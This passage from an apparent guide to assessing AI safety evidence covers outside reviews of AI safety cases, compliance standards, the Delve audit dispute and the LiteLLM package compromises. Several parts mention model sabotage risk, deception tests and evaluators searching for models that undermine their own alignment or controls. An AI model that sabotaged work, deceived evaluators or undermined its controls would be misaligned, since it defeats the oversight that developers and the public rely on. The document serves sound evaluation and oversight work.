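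The reviewers spent much of their effort filling gaps in the safety case. They couldn't tell whether it covered only the model or also the tools, memory and safeguards around it. "Internal deployment" might have meant deployment within DeepMind or across all of Google, which has roughly 185,000 employees. DeepMind described three types of threat but published no structured hazard analysis with causes and severity ratings. It also left "severe harm" undefined, so the reviewers adopted their own threshold of more than $1 billion in losses, more than 100 deaths, or thousands of casualties from a single incident.

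The outside reviewers didn't know whether DeepMind had used the safety case to decide on a release or had published it as research, and they judged it by the standard for a release. That standard is rather harsh if the case was only research, but anyone who cites the case as evidence of safety should expect it to be judged that way.

The reviewers examined the premise about stealth most closely. DeepMind labelled its support for one part of it "threat modelling and examples", but the reviewers found only a short passage comparing AI systems with human employees. They offered two counter-examples, the Knight Capital trading loss and the faulty CrowdStrike update, but only the CrowdStrike update clearly meets their own definition of severe harm. Knight Capital's loss was less than half their threshold, while estimates of the CrowdStrike losses in Britain alone came to $2 billion or more. One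 good counter-example is enough to damage a premise, but the mistake shows why reviewers should have someone check their own arguments.

Two members weighed the test results formally, using the idea behind the likelihood ratio. They judged that the tests moderately supported the claim that Gemini did poorly on these tasks, but only weakly supported the claim that it lacked the abilities that matter in deployment. They gave no point estimates in their main analysis because the items overlapped and any numbers would have been highly subjective. The exercise made them examine the evidence from different angles, much as Bloomfield and Rushby would expect, but they did not find its outputs directly useful. They recommend the exercise if time permits.

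Time may be the biggest obstacle to reviews of this kind. DeepMind meant its case to cover immediate successors of the model for about four months, so a three-month review would leave about one month to act on the findings. The reviewers suggest that with closer contact they could have sent the case back early and asked for the missing analysis. Closer contact would also have given readers DeepMind's answers. DeepMind had no duty to reply, and nobody has measured how many of the reviewers' concerns were right. The reviewers judged the value of their own review, and one of them, Robin Bloomfield, co-created the method they used.

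### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

METR has had much better access. It has reviewed several of the risk reports in which Anthropic argues that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic supplied both redacted and unredacted drafts, which let METR compare what the public would see with what the company had written. In March 2026, METR reviewed two successive versions of a report on the risk of sabotage by the model Claude Opus 4.6. In its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), which covers the later version, METR thought that Anthropic had generally presented its evidence clearly.

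In May 2026, METR published a much more critical review. Anthropic had argued, partly from a survey of its staff, that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating research and development. METR (2026) objected that the sample was small, that the questions were too coarse, and that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". It also pointed out that AI could speed up research dangerously before automating it completely. METR would probably have rejected the conclusion on Anthropic's evidence alone, but accepted it because its own tests and the absence of public reports of such automation suggested that Opus 4.6 couldn't do the work.

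METR supported Anthropic's claim but rejected the argument for it. Someone who read only the verdict would have missed this and counted the review as support for Anthropic's safety case. The distinction matters a great deal if Anthropic uses the same argument for its next model. METR also published separate reviews of the original report and of the corrected version it expected from Anthropic, and it advised readers to start with the original. The corrected version alone would not have shown readers what Anthropic had got wrong.

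The August 2026 report led to a more serious disagreement. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) summarises Anthropic's threshold for dramatically accelerated progress. The company meets it when it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research, and can plausibly attribute the increase to AI. The public report stated that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version that METR read. In the private version, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and thought the true figure was more likely to be lower than higher, but added that it might plausibly exceed two overall. METR calculated from the private report's figures that one of the leading indicators implied a speed-up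 of 1.97.

METR concluded in November that the August report had understated the acceleration. "Less than two" is true of 1.97 but also of 1.2, and METR suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more. A reviewer with only the public report could not have found this problem. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but says it is plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. On 10 November Anthropic stated in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models.

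METR published a separate estimate on the same day as this review. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff worked on it for eleven weeks and held about fifteen interviews. This took more than six person-months, one and a half times the effort of the DeepMind review. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. Such limits are easily lost, as in the summary line of the AP (2026) story, which describes Anthropic as developing its systems about twice as quickly as a year ago but omits the range and the restriction to well-specified tasks.

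Readers can check only part of the reviewers' work. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that the details could help other developers go faster. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, takes METR to be implying that the redacted evidence makes a stronger case than the published evidence. It may do so, but METR also cautions that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Readers therefore have to trust METR's judgement, so its independence and competence matter more than they would if the evidence were public.

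### The terms that Anthropic and OpenAI agreed in autumn 2026

Terms of access changed quickly during 2026. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied only on Anthropic's internal report, and Anthropic could veto or redact anything METR's staff wrote. Anthropic made no redactions, and METR's staff did not change their conclusions. On 15 October, five days before the review came out, Anthropic announced that it had begun to give a METR team "employee-like access". EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) describes six people with company equipment, a workspace in Anthropic's offices and the use of internal tools. Anthropic can require them to redact certain sensitive findings, but Boero (2026) reports in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*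 that it can't veto publication.

A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* introduced pilots with four organisations: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Transluce, a nonprofit, will examine OpenAI's tests for deception, manipulation and similar behaviour. Its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the fullest public account of the terms. Transluce states that its access is not comparable to an employee's. The table compares Transluce's terms with those of METR's November assessment.

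| | METR at Anthropic | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Duration | Eleven weeks, August to October 2026 | Six weeks from early December 2026 |
| Access | Internal training metrics, benchmark scores for unreleased models, interviews with staff. METR neither asked for nor received use of the unreleased models. | A handful of models, including at least one that is only for internal use, with their raw reasoning. Selected tests, transcripts and safety case documents. |
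| Requests for more | Anthropic could decline them. | OpenAI decides. Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI declined. |
| Payment | None, apart from free use of models | None, though OpenAI covers computing costs |
| Redactions | Anthropic could redact non-public information. METR could disclose that it had done so and whether this affected the findings. | OpenAI can request redactions of non-public information. Transluce can disclose whether they affected its conclusions. |

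OpenAI also approves the staff Transluce sends. Disputes can go to OpenAI's executives and then to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will receive the complete findings. The most important restriction is that Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, so the public won't know if the most worrying behaviour turns up in one of those.

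OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had pledged employee-level access, and researchers interviewed for NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) think the programme falls far short of that. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, agrees that it misses the pledge, but is glad it exists and calls the partners credible. Both reactions are reasonable.

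Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a plan for six people to spend four months looking for signs that models try to undermine their own alignment or controls, during training, in evaluations and in internal use. In early December, EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported Apollo's complaint that OpenAI had narrowed the work so much that it might be inconclusive. *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (Faisal, 2026) quotes Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, as saying that OpenAI had reduced the scope to "one part of one model's training". OpenAI calls this a mischaracterisation.

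Apollo's published plan was much broader than that, although it mentioned "scoped rules of access". Outsiders can't settle who is right without seeing the agreement. They know about the dispute only because Apollo had negotiated the right to explain the limits of its work in public. Without that right, readers of the final report might have thought that Apollo had studied the whole programme rather than one part of one model's training.

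### What the developer does with the findings

A review improves a system only if the developer acts on it, and an assessor can judge this only if the developer publishes its replies. OpenAI published at least some of its replies for gpt-oss, a pair of models whose weights it released in August 2025. Anyone can retrain a model once they have its weights, so OpenAI first retrained gpt-oss itself to estimate how dangerous someone else could make it. It asked METR, SecureBio (a biosecurity group) and the computer scientist Daniel Kang to review this method. The reviewers received a draft paper and some unpublished details, and had a one-hour question session with the researchers.

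According to OpenAI's model card for gpt-oss (2025), OpenAI acted on 11 of the reviewers' 22 recommendations. These included 9 of the 12 that the reviewers had marked as highly urgent and 2 of the other 10. Among other changes, OpenAI replaced an outdated virology benchmark and added a test of how well the model could troubleshoot laboratory procedures.

OpenAI also explained why it had declined three urgent recommendations. For example, the reviewers wanted it to drop a biology benchmark, but it had few alternatives, so it kept the benchmark and described its limitations more clearly. Assessors can dispute a stated reason like this instead of having to guess it. The card doesn't give reasons for declining the eight less urgent recommendations. The count also doesn't measure how much safer the method became, since one important recommendation can matter more than ten small ones. OpenAI values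 outside assessors partly as protection against self-confirmation, and publishing its reasons for every refusal would strengthen that protection with little extra work.

### Nimrod and the independent adviser

Britain's Nimrod patrol aircraft had a safety case, an independent adviser and a formal sign-off. In September 2006, Nimrod XV230 caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after mid-air refuelling, and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official inquiry, concluded in *The Nimrod Review* (2009) that the most likely cause was fuel reaching a hot pipe. He thought a careful safety case would have revealed the danger.

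BAE Systems had prepared the safety case for the Ministry of Defence, with the defence technology company QinetiQ as independent adviser. Haddon-Cave found that BAE had left about 40 percent of the hazards "open" and another 30 percent "unclassified" when it presented the work as complete, and had not told the ministry how many there were. QinetiQ should have caught this, but it sent a poorly briefed person to the key meeting, never clarified its role and gave its approval without reading BAE's reports.

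QinetiQ's approval was almost worthless as evidence because it hadn't read the safety case, and someone who hasn't read one will approve a bad one as readily as a good one. QinetiQ still looks independent by the usual tests, since it was a separate company with relevant expertise and was advising the customer, not BAE. The ministry could have discovered with little effort that the review hadn't been done, by asking QinetiQ how many hazards remained open and which ones worried it most. A reviewer who had done the work would have answered easily, and the answer would have been alarming.

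### Peer review by journals and conferences

Developers sometimes support a safety case with a published method and point out that the paper passed peer review. This means a few specialists, usually unpaid, read the paper and recommended publication. They may have corrected mistakes, asked for missing comparisons or made the researchers tone down their conclusions. But they usually judge the paper itself and don't repeat the experiments.

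Reviewers often disagree. In 2014 the organisers of NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, sent 166 submissions to two separate committees. *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (Cortes and Lawrence, 2021) reports that the committees disagreed about whether to accept 43 of them, or 26 percent. If each committee had accepted 22.5 percent of papers at random, roughly the real acceptance rate, they would have disagreed about 35 percent. The organisers repeated the experiment in 2021 with 882 papers. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary as the Field Has Grown?* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) reports disagreement on 23 percent, and estimates that about half of the accepted papers would change if the conference ran the process again.

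Some of this disagreement is about how interesting a paper is, which has little to do with safety. In *What errors do peer reviewers detect, and does training improve their ability to detect them?*, Schroter, Black and colleagues (2008) measured how many errors reviewers find, which is closer to what an assessor needs. They planted nine major errors in each paper and sent the papers to 607 reviewers for the *British Medical Journal*. On the first paper, the reviewers found an average of 2.58 errors, or 29 percent. If three reviewers each independently had a 29 percent chance of finding any given error, together they would miss 36 percent. In practice they would probably miss more, because some errors are harder to spot than others.

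Acceptance by a good journal or conference is modest evidence that a method is sound. It is weaker evidence about a product that uses the method, because the reviewers never saw the product. A paper might show that a training technique makes detectors more reliable in fog, but the team building the sign detector may have applied it incorrectly or may be using a camera for which it doesn't work. Peer review would be stronger evidence about the product if the reviewed study had tested the product itself, as the Michigan researchers did with Epic's model. An assessor should also ask whether other groups have got the method to work, because a successful replication tests things that reviewers can't check by reading the paper.

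### Questions to ask when reading a review

An assessor who receives an outside review can begin with these questions:

- Scope: which version of the system, which setting and which claims did the reviewers examine? As METR (2026) points out, its review of the case for Opus 4.6 and less capable models does not apply to the later Claude Mythos Preview.
- Appointment: who chose the reviewers, who paid them, and what would they lose by giving a bad verdict?
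- Effort: how many people spent how many days on the work, and what are they experts in?
- Access: did they read documents, rerun the developer's tests, or test the system on data of their own? What did they ask for and not get?
- Publication: could the developer veto or redact the report, and did any redaction affect the conclusions?
- Grounds: if the reviewers agreed that the system was safe, did the developer's evidence persuade them or did they rely on something else?
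- Open findings: how many problems did they report, how many remain open, and which of those affect the worst hazards? If there were no findings at all, what did the reviewers do with their time?
- Replies: what did the developer change, what did it decline to change and why, and have the reviewers checked the changes?

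## Choosing a standard and checking that a system complies

Outside reviewers choose their own questions, so two good teams can examine the same system and check quite different things. A standard sets the questions in advance. Committees of engineers, companies and regulators write most standards, and a developer that complies with one has met requirements that nobody tailored to its product. An assessor can draw different conclusions from compliance depending on whether the requirements cover the organisation, the way it develops software, its safety argument or the performance of the finished product.

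### What each kind of standard requires

ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, is a management-system standard for organisations that develop or use AI. It requires them to adopt an AI policy, assign responsibilities, assess the risks and effects of their AI systems, audit themselves and correct the problems they find. An annex lists 38 controls, such as procedures for documenting data, and an organisation may leave some out if it gives reasons. The organisation also sets its own criteria for acceptable risk. An assessor can conclude from compliance that the organisation has a working routine for finding and handling risks. Compliance can't establish that a model's risk is below a particular level, because the standard doesn't set a limit.

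Development standards cover how a particular product is developed. The main ones are DO-178C for software on aircraft, ISO 26262 for electronics and software in road vehicles, and IEC 62304 for medical software. They require the developer to plan the work, write requirements, test the code against them and control changes. Compliance shows that the developer did these things with the required rigour, but it doesn't provide a failure rate. ISO 26262 sets a target of fewer than 10⁻⁸ random hardware failures an hour for the most critical functions, but for software it specifies only methods, because nobody knows how to calculate a failure rate from the way a team wrote its code.

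UL 4600, an American standard for vehicles that drive without human supervision, requires a safety case and lists the topics the case must address, but sets no test mileage or pass mark. Compliance means that the developer has dealt with each topic or explained why it is irrelevant, and that an independent assessor has checked this. This helps guard against forgotten hazards, but whether the argument is convincing is still a matter of judgement.

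Compliance with a performance standard comes closest to direct evidence. The 2017 edition of ISO 80601-2-61, for example, limits the error of clip-on devices that measure oxygen in the blood. Their root-mean-square error, a kind of average that gives extra weight to large errors, must be no more than 4 percentage points when oxygen saturation is between 70 and 100 percent. A device that complies was this accurate overall for the people tested, but it can still be unreliable for some of them. If the error is 3 points for 90 percent of the readings and 8 points for the other 10 percent, the root-mean-square error is √(0.9 × 3² + 0.1 × 8²), or 3.8 points, and the device passes. If the people with 8-point errors all have dark skin, the device is unreliable for them. Doctors have found that these devices overestimate oxygen more often in patients with darker skin.

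A developer should therefore start from the claim it needs to support. The team with the road-sign detector could use ISO 26262 for the car's computer and conventional code, and ISO/PAS 8800, a newer document about AI in road vehicles, for the detector itself. ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise when nothing is broken, such as a camera that can't see through fog. If the car has no driver, the team also needs UL 4600 or a similar standard. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate may be easier to get than any of these, but it won't support a claim about missed stop signs.

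### How rigour rises with the severity of failure

DO-178C assigns software to one of five levels according to the worst effect its failure could have on the aircraft. The level determines how many objectives the developer must meet and how many of them must be checked by someone other than the person who did the work.

| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Objectives | Objectives needing an independent check | How thoroughly tests must cover the code |
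|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic, usually with loss of the aircraft | 71 | 30 | Every condition must be shown to affect its decision |
| B | Hazardous, with serious or fatal injuries to a few people | 69 | 18 | Every outcome of every decision |
| C | Major, with discomfort or possible injuries | 62 | 5 | Every statement |
| D | Minor, with slightly more work for the crew | 26 | 2 | No requirement |
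| E | None | 0 | 0 | No requirement |

The number of objectives hardly changes between levels A and B, but the number of independent checks falls by 40 percent. The largest drop in objectives is between C and D. At level D the developer must still test the software against its main requirements, but nobody has to review the source code or measure how much of it the tests cover. "Developed to DO-178C" can therefore describe very different amounts of work, so an assessor has to ask which level the developer followed.

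The required level of rigour is appropriate only if the hazard analysis behind it matches how the system is used. Suppose engineers class a sign detector as a minor convenience because it only shows the speed limit on the dashboard. A later version of the car uses the detector to decide when to brake. The detector's old compliance records are still accurate, but the level of rigour they describe is too low for its new use.

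### Clauses that fit learned components badly

Most development standards require tracing, which links each requirement to the code that implements it and each piece of code back to a requirement. Reviewers use the links to find requirements that nobody implemented and code that nobody asked for. In a neural network, the requirement to find stop signs links to all the weights, as do the requirements for every other kind of sign. A developer can draw these links and formally comply, but the links would be the same for a network that had learned nothing. Locherer, Kordovan and colleagues (2026), in *The Missing Link to Safe AI Homologation*, attribute the problem to a "semantic gap", the lack of a specification of which output belongs to which input.

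Structural coverage, which measures how much of the code the tests run, is even easier to satisfy without learning anything. At level A of DO-178C, tests have to show that each condition can change the outcome of a decision by itself. The rule "brake if the sign is near and either the car is fast or the road is wet" has three conditions, which can combine in eight ways, and four well-chosen tests are enough. Meeting this requirement is demanding for a program with thousands of such rules.

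The code that runs a typical image network contains very few decisions. It multiplies and adds numbers in the same order for every image and replaces negative results with zero, so a single image executes nearly every line. That image produces millions of intermediate results, some positive and some negative, which cover both outcomes of the most common decision. A few more images, with and without signs, would cover the code that filters the detections. A team could therefore report complete level A coverage after testing perhaps ten images, even for the detector that never finds 50 of the 1,000 stop signs.

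Clauses about changes have a similar weakness. IEC 62304 requires developers to identify which parts of the software a change affects so that they can retest those parts. Retraining usually affects the whole network, so this analysis rarely narrows down what they need to retest.

Many clauses in older standards still apply to AI systems. In a vision system, for example, the camera driver and the code that resizes images are ordinary software, and the neural network runs on ordinary hardware. Requirements for version control fit particularly well, provided the developer also applies them to the training data, labels and settings. For the learned part, newer standards rely more on requirements for data, tests under varied conditions and monitoring after release.

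In an example of such monitoring from Locherer and colleagues, a safety performance indicator for a system that detects people could count how many frames in a row it misses a person. A count above a chosen limit, such as five, would be a sign that the safety argument no longer holds. At 30 frames a second, five frames last a sixth of a second. The indicator checks a claim in the safety case directly, which an average detection rate may not do. But a detector can't count the people it has missed, so the developer needs another source of information, such as a second sensor or later frames in which the person does appear.

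### Standards for learned components in late 2026

| Sector | Standard | What it covers | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Road | ISO/PAS 8800 | AI in road vehicles, including data, testing, the safety argument and monitoring | Published in December 2024 as a provisional specification |
| Road | UL 4600 | Safety cases for vehicles without human supervision | Third edition, 2023 |
| Aviation | ED-324/ARP6983 | Aircraft and ground systems that use machine learning | Draft, with publication planned for 31 December 2026 |
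| Medicine | IEC 62304 | Medical software in general, with no clauses specific to learned components | Published in 2006 and amended in 2015 |
| Medicine | AAMI TIR34971 | Risk management for medical devices that use machine learning | Guidance, published in 2023 |
| Nuclear | IEC 60880 | Software for the most important safety functions, with no clauses specific to learned components | Published in 2006 |
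| Nuclear | IEC TR 63468 | Uses of AI in nuclear facilities | Published technical report, without requirements |
| General-purpose AI | ISO/IEC 42001 | The organisation that develops or uses AI | Published in December 2023 and open to certification |
| Several sectors | ISO/IEC TR 5469 | AI in or around safety functions | Technical report, published in 2024 |
| High-risk systems under the EU's AI Act | A set from the European bodies CEN and CENELEC | Quality management, risk management, data, accuracy, robustness and security | The quality-management draft, prEN 18286, went out for public comment in October 2025. The target for the set was the end of 2026. |

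The letters in a standard's name show what kind of document it is. PAS stands for "publicly available specification", which ISO issues when it wants a document in use before there is enough agreement for a full standard. TR stands for "technical report", which gives information and sets no requirements. Locherer and colleagues list ISO/IEC TR 5469, UL 4600 and ISO/PAS 8800 as documents that mandate a safety argument, but TR 5469 is a technical report, so it can only recommend one. If a developer claims to comply with TR 5469, this means only that they followed some of its advice, and the assessor should ask which parts.

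Aviation shows how long it can take to write a standard for AI. SAE International, an engineering society, and EUROCAE, which writes European aviation standards, formed a joint committee in 2019. SAE International's *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems* (2021) explained why the industry could not reliably apply its existing standards to AI. In August 2025, SAE International and EUROCAE (2025) expected to publish the new standard, ED-324, in June 2026. EUROCAE's *WG-114* page now gives the publication date as 31 December 2026, with reports on use cases and reinforcement learning to follow in June 2027. Any claim of compliance with ED-324 made in early December 2026 can therefore refer only to a draft.

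A product that follows one of the European standards can be presumed to meet the law, but only once the EU has listed that standard in its Official Journal. An assessor who sees one cited should check that it is listed there.

The only standard the table lists for general-purpose AI applies to the organisation rather than the system. Standards in the other sectors start from a defined function, such as detecting signs, and a general-purpose model has no such function. In 2025 the European Commission published a code of practice for general-purpose models, but it is voluntary and is not a technical standard. Its signatories largely decide for themselves how much risk is acceptable.

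### How to check a claim of compliance

An assessor who receives a certificate, or a statement such as "we comply with ISO 26262", can go through these steps.

1. Find the edition. A newer one may contain the clauses that matter most for a learned component.
2. Read the scope statement, which names the product, site or activity that the assessment covered.
3. List the exclusions, and check whether any of them concern a serious hazard.
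4. Go through the clauses and ask for the evidence for each. If there are too many, start with those that affect the worst hazards and add a random sample.
5. Examine every deviation. The developer should explain what the clause is meant to achieve and how it has achieved this in another way.
6. Find out who did the assessment and who accredited them.
7. Check the expiry date, and whether anyone has suspended or withdrawn the certificate.
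8. Compare the version that the assessors examined with the one in use.

A certificate's scope can be much narrower than its name suggests. In a SOC 2 report, for example, an accountancy firm gives its opinion on a company's controls for security, and sometimes related matters, using criteria from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants. A Type 1 report covers the design of the controls on one date, and a Type 2 report also covers whether they worked over a period.

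METR's *System and Organization Controls Report (SOC 2 Type 1)* (2025) limits its scope on the cover to the design of security controls, as of 1 August 2025, on one platform that METR uses to run evaluations. It provides no evidence about whether the controls worked in practice or how well METR judges AI models, though a hurried reader might take "METR has a SOC 2 report" to cover both.

The auditor's conclusion in a Type 2 report covers a set period and depends on stated conditions. Iterative makes tools for machine-learning teams. In its *A Type 2 Independent Service Auditor's Report on Controls Relevant To Security* (2024), the auditor concludes that Iterative's controls worked from 9 September to 9 December 2024, assuming that certain controls at its suppliers and customers worked too. A customer that hasn't set up its share of those controls can't rely on this conclusion.

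Step 6 is often confusing because ISO doesn't certify anybody. A certification body audits the company, and a national accreditation body, such as UKAS in Britain or ANAB in the United States, checks that the certification body is competent. ISO/IEC 42006, published in 2025, adds requirements for certification bodies that audit AI management systems. An unaccredited body can also issue a certificate, which may look just as official. Looking up the certificate number in the accreditation body's or certification body's register takes a few minutes. Certificates for management systems normally last three years, with shorter surveillance audits every year.

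For step 8, the developer can calculate a cryptographic fingerprint of the weights in the product and compare it with the fingerprint in the assessment report. If the report contains no fingerprint, nobody can show that the assessors examined the current model, even if the report names the product.

### One clause of IEC 62304, worked through

Suppose a company makes software that looks for collapsed lungs on chest X-rays so that a radiologist can read the urgent images first. A missed case could delay treatment and lead to a death, so the software falls in class C, the strictest of the standard's three classes. To save time, the team started from a network someone else had trained on everyday photographs.

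IEC 62304 calls ready-made components of this kind SOUP, for "software of unknown provenance". Clause 5.3.3 requires the developer to specify what each one must do, and how well, for the device to fulfil its intended use. The details below are invented.

| | The developer's evidence | The assessor's finding |
|---|---|---|
| First submission | "The network recognises 80 percent of objects in a well-known photo collection." | Not met. This describes the network, and the clause asks what the device needs from it. |
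| Second submission | The network must accept X-rays with 4,096 shades of grey, process each within 5 seconds, and give the same output for the same image every time. | The requirements follow from the intended use. Now check that the component meets them. |
| Test record | Average time 2.1 seconds. A hundred repeated images gave identical outputs. | Met for speed and repeatability. There is no test of the shades of grey. |
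| Source code for loading images | The code converts each X-ray to 256 shades, because the original network used ordinary photographs. | The component doesn't meet its first requirement. Open. |
| Correction | The code now passes all 4,096 shades to the network. The team retrained it and reran every test. | Closed for version 2.4, whose fingerprint is in the report. |

Reducing 4,096 shades to 256 merges each group of 16 neighbouring shades into one. The edge of a collapsed lung can be very faint. If it differs from its surroundings by 10 shades, both will fall into the same group for 6 of the 16 positions the darker shade can have in its group, and the edge will disappear. The problem is easy to fix, but someone has to compare the requirement with the code to notice it. An assessor who only checked that a requirements document existed would have accepted the second submission.

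If the team had wanted to keep 256 shades, it could have asked for a deviation from its own requirement, supported by a test comparing both settings on several hundred X-rays with faint edges. Arguing that other products also use 256 shades would not have been enough, because that doesn't address the reason for the requirement.

Once the finding is closed, the assessor can conclude that the team has specified what the device needs from the network and that version 2.4 provides it. These conclusions don't establish how many collapsed lungs the device finds, because the team could have done all the tests in the table without showing the network an image of one.

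### Certifying an organisation and judging a model

The X-ray company might also hold an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate. To award it, auditors would have interviewed staff and looked at the company's policies and a sample of its project files. If the company has 20 models and the auditors choose 3 at random, they have an 85 percent chance of missing a single model that lacks a proper risk assessment. For the models they did choose, they would check that the company had assessed the risks and acted on the results. They would not normally run the models on X-rays of their own.

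The standard is about management, so this isn't a fault in it. A company with a good management routine is more likely to notice when one of its models fails, which matters to a customer who will depend on its updates for ten years. But the customer still needs evidence about the model it is buying.

European machinery law makes the same distinction. The Machinery Regulation, which applies from 20 January 2027, generally requires an outside assessor, known as a notified body, for safety components that use machine learning. Locherer and colleagues describe three routes for this assessment. The notified body can examine a sample of the product, after which the manufacturer is responsible for making the rest match it. It can also examine every unit, or assess the manufacturer's quality system, in which case the certificate mainly concerns the organisation.

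Locherer and colleagues read the AI Act as adding closer scrutiny of the model in an AI component, whichever route the manufacturer chooses. The notified body can examine the data sets, ask for further evidence, gain access to the model and require retraining if the model falls short. They warn that too few notified bodies may have the right expertise, and that neither law defines the "self-evolving behaviour" that can trigger an outside assessment. A manufacturer that retrains its detector every month has good reason to ask its notified body early which updates will need a new assessment.

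### Delve and LiteLLM

A certificate is very weak evidence if nobody did the audit. Delve, an American start-up founded in 2023, sells software that helps companies obtain SOC 2 reports and certificates for ISO 27001, the management-system standard for information security. In March 2026, DeepDelver (2026) accused the company of producing fake compliance in a piece titled *Delve*. DeepDelver is the pseudonym of someone who says they worked for a Delve customer and investigated with people from other customers after a leaked spreadsheet exposed customers' audit reports.

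The main allegations are these:

- Delve wrote the auditors' tests and conclusions before any auditor had looked at the evidence, and the audit firms approved them without real checks.
- The platform supplied invented records, including minutes of board meetings that never took place.
- Every customer received the same ten default risks for its risk assessment.
- Customers could publish a web page listing their security measures before doing any of the work, and more than half of the measures on DeepDelver's own page were never in place.

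According to Corporate Compliance Insights, a trade publication, 493 of the 494 SOC 2 reports that DeepDelver's group examined were allegedly nearly identical.

Delve denied all this in its *Response to Misleading Claims*. It said that independent, licensed auditors test the controls and issue the final reports, and that customers can bring their own auditor. It said the minutes and policies were templates that customers are responsible for adapting. It also argued that similar reports are to be expected when companies adopt the same controls.

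That last argument is reasonable for the parts of a report that list the controls, but much weaker for the test results, because real companies forget things. If each of 50 controls has a 1 percent chance of failing its test, about 40 percent of honest reports, or roughly 195 out of 494, will record at least one failure. DeepDelver recalls Delve promising that auditors had never flagged a problem with its process. An assessor who can see many reports from one auditor should count the failures, since a long run with none would be much more suspicious than repeated wording.

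Delve says that its customers receive a draft report to edit before the auditors test the controls. This can be legitimate, because the company under audit normally writes the description of its own system. It would be improper if the draft already contained the auditor's conclusions, and the two sides disagree about whether it did.

In a later statement, *Delve sets the record straight on anonymous attacks*, Delve's chief executive, Kaushik, apologised to customers and admitted that the company "fell short of the standard we hold ourselves to". Kaushik announced free repeat audits, the removal of audit firms that didn't meet Delve's standards, and an end to automation involved in the auditors' work. But the statement also describes the accusations as a smear campaign by an attacker who had bought Delve's product under false pretences and stolen data. The Tech's *Delve, AI start-up founded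 by MIT dropouts, accused of fraud* reports that the start-up accelerator Y Combinator removed Delve from its directory. Customers who doubted their reports had good reason to accept a repeat audit, but the changes don't prove that Delve fabricated evidence, and the founders still deny fraud.

The dispute became linked to an attack on LiteLLM, an open-source program that connects other software to many language models and therefore handles many access keys. According to TechInformed, LiteLLM's website described the company as certified for SOC 2 Type 2 and ISO 27001. The company had reportedly obtained both certifications through Delve. On 24 March 2026, days after Delve's first denial, attackers uploaded two malicious versions of LiteLLM to PyPI, the main public library of Python packages. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) reports that they were available for about 40 minutes and contained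 code to steal passwords and keys.

In *Security Townhall Updates*, Dholakia and Jaff (2026) trace the attack to Trivy, a security scanner that LiteLLM ran automatically while preparing releases. LiteLLM hadn't fixed the scanner to a known version, and a compromised copy could read the long-lived passwords used for publishing. Auditors routinely ask whether a company scans its software for vulnerabilities, and LiteLLM could truthfully have answered yes, even though the attackers got in through the scanner.

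The attack isn't evidence that Delve's audits were fake. A careful auditor might have objected to the passwords, or might not have looked at the release process at all. In *LiteLLM + Vanta*, Dholakia announced that the company would seek new certification for both standards with Vanta, another compliance platform, and look for independent auditors. On 8 September LiteLLM announced a new SOC 2 Type 2 report in *Our Updated SOC 2 Type 2 Report Is Available* and said that an independent auditor had validated it.

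It happened again forty-three days later, on 21 October, when LiteLLM's own release pipeline, in the company's words, "built, signed and published" a malicious version, 1.107.0. *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Jensen and Wang, 2026) traced it to a master key that had ended up in a public repository in May. LiteLLM had noticed at the time and deleted the file, but *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users* (Martin, 2026) reports that the company never revoked the key. The security company Wiz put the number of downloads at about 49,000.

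LiteLLM had introduced signatures after the March attack so that users could verify that a release came from the company. Version 1.107.0 did come from the company, so checking its signature would not have revealed a problem. The new SOC 2 report could not have covered that version, because it described a period that ended before the version existed. The exposed key reflects worse on the audit, since it had been public for months by September, but an auditor who saw a record that the file had been deleted could easily have assumed the problem was solved. It would have been better to check whether the old key still worked.

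LiteLLM has since changed how it signs releases. Its *Data Privacy and Security* page now lists only a SOC 2 Type II report under audits and certificates. The page doesn't include ISO 27001, for which the company also announced new certification in March, so a customer who needs that certificate should ask to see it and look up its number.

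## Whether systems that comply with standards are safer

How much a genuine certificate should count as evidence of safety depends on whether the standard behind it makes systems safer, which is hard to find out. In *Planning the Unplanned Experiment*, Graydon and Holloway describe reliance on an untested standard as an experiment, because developers build software to the standard and learn only later whether the resulting systems are safe. They call the experiment unplanned because hardly anyone collects the data needed to judge clearly whether the standard works.

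### Four meanings of "it works"

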